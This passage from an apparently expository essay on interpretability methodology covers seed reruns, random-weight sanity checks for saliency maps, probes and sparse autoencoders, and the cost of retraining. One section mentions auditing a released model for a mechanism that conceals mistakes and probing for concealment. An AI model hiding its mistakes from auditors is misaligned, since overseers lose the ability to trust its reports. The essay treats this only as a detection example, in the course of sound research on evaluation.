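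Biderman and colleagues point out that researchers who find a circuit in GPT-2 small usually don't know whether it exists in GPT-2 medium, in another seed or earlier in training. They see a similar habit in research on language, where people train models on text that is at least 90% English and then write about "language models". Under the "Bender rule", authors should name the language they studied. Interpretability researchers could similarly name the model they studied and limit their claim to it in one sentence.

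In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) propose that researchers use reruns to find what stays the same across conditions and implementations, and revise the level of their explanation to match. In all five GPT-2 siblings, for example, one head in layer 8 and one in the next two layers are enough to flip the answer, but the particular heads differ between siblings. An explanation could therefore specify the layers without naming the heads.

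### When one network is enough

If a model that a company is about to release contains a mechanism for concealing mistakes, the absence of that mechanism from ten unreleased models trained from other seeds should not reassure an auditor. Biderman and colleagues accept that explaining why one model gave one answer is useful for product assurance and compliance, although they consider it limited as science.

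The auditor is right about the released model, but audits often lead to broader claims. If the company says that its training method prevents the mechanism, the claim is about the method in general, and one run is weak evidence for it. Similarly, a probe direction that the auditor uses to detect concealment in this model may be meaningless in the next one, even if the company changes only the seed.

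Another objection is that a mechanism shown by intervention is real whether or not any other network has it. If swapping the outputs of two attention heads nearly always reverses the answer in one GPT-2 model, those heads affect the answer in that model. One network can also prove that something is possible, such as a transformer learning to add numbers by rotating points on a circle.

Hu and colleagues reply that an intervention can show that a component matters without showing what it does. In their example from neuroscience, temporarily silencing one region of a zebra finch's brain stops its singing at once, but the song recovers after permanent damage to that region. The sudden loss came partly from disruption to other circuits. Transformers can also compensate when a head is removed, to a degree that depends on the input. This is a good reason to design better interventions, but more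 seeds wouldn't help much because a misdescribed mechanism can recur in every run, as in the dispute over how small networks combine permutations.

Retraining can make an ambiguous question look like a difference between networks. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* describes a system with an input $X$ that is 0 or 1. Two components, $A$ and $B$, both copy the input, and the output is 1 if either of them is 1. A standard circuit test switches off everything outside the proposed circuit, and $A$ and $B$ each pass it alone. Suppose someone trains 100 such networks and searches each for the smallest circuit. Because the two circuits are equally small, the search might return $A$ in half of the networks and $B$ in the rest, although all 100 contain both. An intervention on one network resolves the ambiguity. With the input at 0, setting $B$ to 1 changes the output to 1. An explanation that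 includes only $A$ can't predict this change.

Biderman and colleagues also acknowledge an objection to their own position, which is that researchers who average over seeds treat whatever is specific to one seed as noise, when it may be what is worth explaining. For example, one of the 100 fine-tuned BERTs did far better than average on sentences with swapped subjects and objects, and someone might reasonably want to know what happened in that run.

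This is an objection to averaging more than to retraining. Researchers can report their runs one by one, and without the other 99 nobody would have known that this one was unusual. But it matters whether they are asking about one run or about the average over many. Biderman and colleagues give the example of data attribution, which tries to identify the training examples most responsible for a behaviour. Some methods estimate an example's influence over many reshuffled training runs, while others keep the actual run fixed. Examples seen late in training have more influence, so one that happened to come near the end could matter a lot to this model but very little on average. Both answers can be correct, and papers often confuse them.

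| Claim | Are other seeds needed? |
|---|---|
| These components make the released model refuse a request | No, interventions on that model are enough |
| A transformer can learn to add by rotation | No, one example proves it |
| Models from this recipe usually do the task with two late heads | Yes, with a count of the runs in which it holds |
| This fine-tuning method changes a model's internals | Yes, from reruns of the fine-tuning, and a difference inside the seed band is a non-detection |
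| Some property of the training data produced the mechanism | Yes, along with runs in which that property is different |
| A probe built on this model will work on its successor | Yes, and then a test on the successor |

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* exempts exploratory work from its own statistical demands because such work is meant to generate hypotheses. It makes sense to exempt exploratory work from needing evidence from other seeds too, provided that researchers present the result as a hypothesis.

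### Networks that have learned nothing

Some researchers instead compare a trained network with one that has random weights. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) used this comparison to test heatmaps that are supposed to show which pixels an image classifier relied on. They replaced a trained classifier's weights with random ones, layer by layer, starting from the output. A heatmap that depends on what the network learned should change as more layers become random.

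The heatmaps from plain gradients and GradCAM changed when layers were randomized, but those from Guided Backprop and Guided GradCAM stayed almost the same even when every layer was random. The heatmaps from these last two methods also looked much like the output of an edge detector, a simple program that outlines shapes and has no access to the classifier. People who judged them by eye had probably been impressed by outlines of the object in the photograph.

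In another test, Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the training labels and trained networks until they had memorized more than 95% of the shuffled labels. This serves as a control because the networks were trained, but there was no real relationship between images and labels for them to learn. Guided Backprop still highlighted plausible parts of handwritten digits.

The result for integrated gradients, which combine gradients with the pixel values, depends on how the heatmaps are compared. A bird remains visible after several layers are randomized if the comparison ignores whether each pixel counted for or against the answer. If the comparison includes these signs, the correlation with the original heatmap falls to zero almost immediately. *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (2022) cites this and other evidence that a method can fail the check for reasons unrelated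 to whether it depends on the model, such as the choice of task. *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods* (2022), a review of ways to evaluate explanations, calls passing the check necessary but not sufficient, and recommends several random draws in case two heatmaps are similar by chance.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* turns the comparison into a statistical test. Its title refers to a 2009 study that put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. A standard analysis without a correction for multiple comparisons found brain activity that seemed to track the people's emotions. To run the equivalent test on a neural network, a researcher applies the same method to $B$ copies with random weights and calculates

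$$\hat p = \frac{1 + \#\{b : T_b \ge T\}}{B + 1}$$

where $T$ is the score for the trained network and $T_b$ is the score for random copy $b$. The smallest possible p-value is $1/(B+1)$, so reaching 0.05 takes 19 copies. That is the same number as in the rank bound for fine-tuning reruns, but these copies need no training.

The paper applies the test to probes on BERT, with 100 random copies. Probes for the sentiment of movie reviews beat guessing at every layer, but the test could not distinguish the trained network from the random ones at any layer. For parts of speech, only the middle layers passed. The other layers may still contain the information, because much of it is available from the identity of each word and survives a pass through random layers.

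How much to randomize depends on the question. In an experiment on Pythia-160M, the paper kept the trained word embeddings and randomized only the layers above them. Probes predicted the latitude and longitude of places from their names. The embeddings alone explained about 45% of the variation. By the last layer, this had fallen to 38% in the partly randomized network and risen slightly in the trained one. Comparing the two networks therefore shows what the trained layers add, which is much less than a comparison with guessing would suggest.

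### Random networks and random dictionaries

Researchers have applied two versions of this control to sparse autoencoders. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained autoencoders on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies of those models with random weights. They then generated and scored automatic descriptions of the features. The scores for the trained and random versions overlapped for the largest model, but the random versions scored lower for the smallest.

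One possible explanation is that text is already sparse. A rare word such as "serendipitous" has its own embedding, random layers pass along a scrambled version of it, and the autoencoder can learn a feature for that word. When Heap and colleagues gave every occurrence of a word a fresh random embedding, scores fell to about chance. They also found that the number of different tokens that activate each feature rises with depth in trained models, as expected if later layers combine words into more abstract ideas. In random models, features tend to activate on only one or a few tokens, even in later layers. So trained networks do contain something that random ones lack, but the usual score doesn't detect it. Heap and colleagues say explicitly that their result doesn't show that autoencoders learn nothing from trained models.

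In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) used a trained language model but randomized part of the autoencoder. In one baseline, each feature's direction stays at its random starting value, and the autoencoder learns only what activates the feature. In another, the autoencoder learns the direction, but what activates the feature is random. A "soft-frozen" baseline lets each direction change but keeps its cosine similarity with the starting direction at 0.8 or higher.

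The baselines came close to ordinary autoencoders on automated interpretability scores (0.87 against 0.90), on finding single features that identify a concept (0.69 against 0.72) and on editing facts by changing features (0.73 against 0.72). But soft-frozen directions aren't fully random, because a direction with a cosine of 0.8 to its starting point can still have a cosine of 0.6 with something useful it has learned. Completely frozen directions do worse on some tests. They explained 58% of the variance in one comparison where the ordinary autoencoder explained 85%, and they scored 0.57 to 0.62 on editing, against 0.72 to 0.74. They could still match ordinary directions on the concept test, which is a serious problem for that test. With tens of thousands of features to choose from, some will fit a concept by luck.

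Korznikov and colleagues got a clearer result with artificial data, using activations generated from 3,200 known features, some much more common than others. Three of the four types of autoencoder explained about 71% of the variance but recovered only 7% to 9% of the features, almost all of them among the most common. They present their results as a criticism of how people evaluate autoencoders and don't reject the method itself.

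Changing the tool seed would reveal a frozen dictionary, because its random directions would have no close match in the new one. The language model Gemma-2-2B has 2,304 dimensions, and the dictionary used for it has 73,728 directions. If two dictionaries of that size were random, the best match for a typical direction would have a cosine of only about 0.09. Features that recur between ordinary autoencoders are therefore evidence of learning, which the concept test can't provide. They may still have been learned from the text rather than from anything the language model does with it, and only a comparison with an untrained language model can help rule that out.

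### What each reference can miss

Applying a method to an untrained network tests whether the method finds structure that training didn't create. Retraining the network with a different seed tests whether a finding depends on the seed, and a finding can pass either test while failing the other.

Guided Backprop heatmaps barely change when random weights replace the trained ones, so they should also barely change across seeds. A researcher who compared only retrained classifiers would see close agreement and might conclude that they all rely on the same parts of the image. Comparing them with an untrained classifier would show that the agreement comes from the method and the image.

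Conversely, suppose a researcher examines one seed of Pythia-14M and reports that its previous-token head is in layer 3. The finding easily passes a comparison with the untrained network, because such heads form only during training. Training creates the head in every run, but in other seeds it is in layer 4.

Researchers who plan to compare a finding against both an untrained network and a second pretrained one should start with the untrained network, because it needs no training. If the finding is no stronger in the original model than in the untrained network, a second pretraining run isn't worthwhile.

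### What retraining costs

Sellam and colleagues estimate that training each of the MultiBERTs took about 1,728 TPU-hours, or 43,200 for all 25. They put the emissions from all their experiments at about 12 tonnes of carbon dioxide, or 2.6 after allowing for the clean energy in Google's Iowa data centre. Showing that a circuit appears in at least 95% of runs would require finding it in every one of 59 runs. Training that many BERT-base models would take about 102,000 TPU-hours, and BERT-base is tiny by current standards.

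Public collections save other researchers from training these models themselves, and they now include somewhat larger models. Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo (2026) used three collections with independent seeds in *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models*. Pythia goes up to 410 million parameters with as many as ten seeds, DataDecide up to 1.3 billion with three, and Delphi up to 9.7 billion with three. They also found a separate pair of 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia models. For much larger models, they paired different releases that share their early training, such as DeepSeek-V3 and V3.1. No collection comparable to the MultiBERTs exists at the scale of the leading commercial models. Three seeds are also very few. Even if a circuit appears in all three, the 95% lower confidence bound on the share of seeds that produce it is only 37%.

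Three seeds can be enough for a large and steady effect. *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026) tests whether language models benefit from training on artificial bracket sequences before ordinary text. Most of its experiments use one seed, but the central one, on three-billion-parameter models, uses three. The average test score rose by 1.9, 1.9 and 1.7 points, which gives a t-interval of roughly 1.5 to 2.1. On a test of grammar, the effect ranged from −0.3 to +0.9, so a single run could have shown either a gain or a loss. Repeating only the central experiment is a good compromise when a few extra runs are possible.

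### What can stand in for new seeds

Most researchers can't retrain the model they study, so they vary something else.

**Later training.** Researchers can branch off from a partly trained model and finish it several times with the data in different orders. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues tested how much variation this preserves, using small models that predict text one byte at a time. They measured the spread, which is how much the loss improves when one pools the models' predictions. It is zero if all the models agree. If the branches share a fraction $s$ of their training, the share of the spread lost is about

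$$0.857\,s^{0.445}$$

Branching halfway through training loses 63% of the spread, and branching with 10% of training left loses about 82%. The spread behaves roughly like a variance, so the standard deviation shrinks less, to about 61% and 43% of its full value. LoRA branches had a half to a quarter of the spread of branches that trained all the weights. A seed band from LoRA reruns is the right reference for a claim about that fine-tuning, but it could be far too narrow for a claim about pretraining. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues suggest using the formula in reverse to estimate the full spread from late branches, which take less compute. That might work for predictions, but nobody has shown that circuits or features follow the same formula.

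Checkpoints from a single run take even less compute to obtain, and many are public. They can show when a mechanism forms and whether it lasts, but not whether it would form in another run.

Smaller models make it practical to train many seeds, and they are the best place to find out what kinds of variation exist. But they probably exaggerate how much the outputs of larger models vary. Fehlauer and colleagues suggest that a model may need a certain size before reruns settle on similar predictions. The change with size is gradual, though. If the trend continues in the public families that Ravanbakhsh and colleagues measured, a model 100 times larger would still have about 40% to 58% of the spread, so seeds would still matter at scale. A small model may also be unable to do the task, or may be near the size at which only some seeds succeed.

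Testing a claim on another model family changes the data, the architecture and the seed together. If the same mechanism appears in Pythia, Llama and Qwen, it doesn't depend on one particular initialization, and this is better evidence of generality than finding it in five seeds of one training recipe. If the mechanism is missing from one family, the result is harder to interpret, because any of the differences could be responsible. Testing one model from each family also doesn't show how often the mechanism appears within a recipe.

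AI agents can now do much of the work of testing a finding on another model. In *The Story is Not the Science*, Bai, Baumgartner and colleagues (2026) built agents that rerun interpretability projects and check whether the findings hold for new models or new data. They tested these agents on 30 projects, 20 produced by AI agents and ten by people. More than 90% had at least one reproducibility failure, largely because of errors when running the code. Such errors don't make a finding false, but they do mean that for many projects the first step should be to get the original analysis running on the original model.
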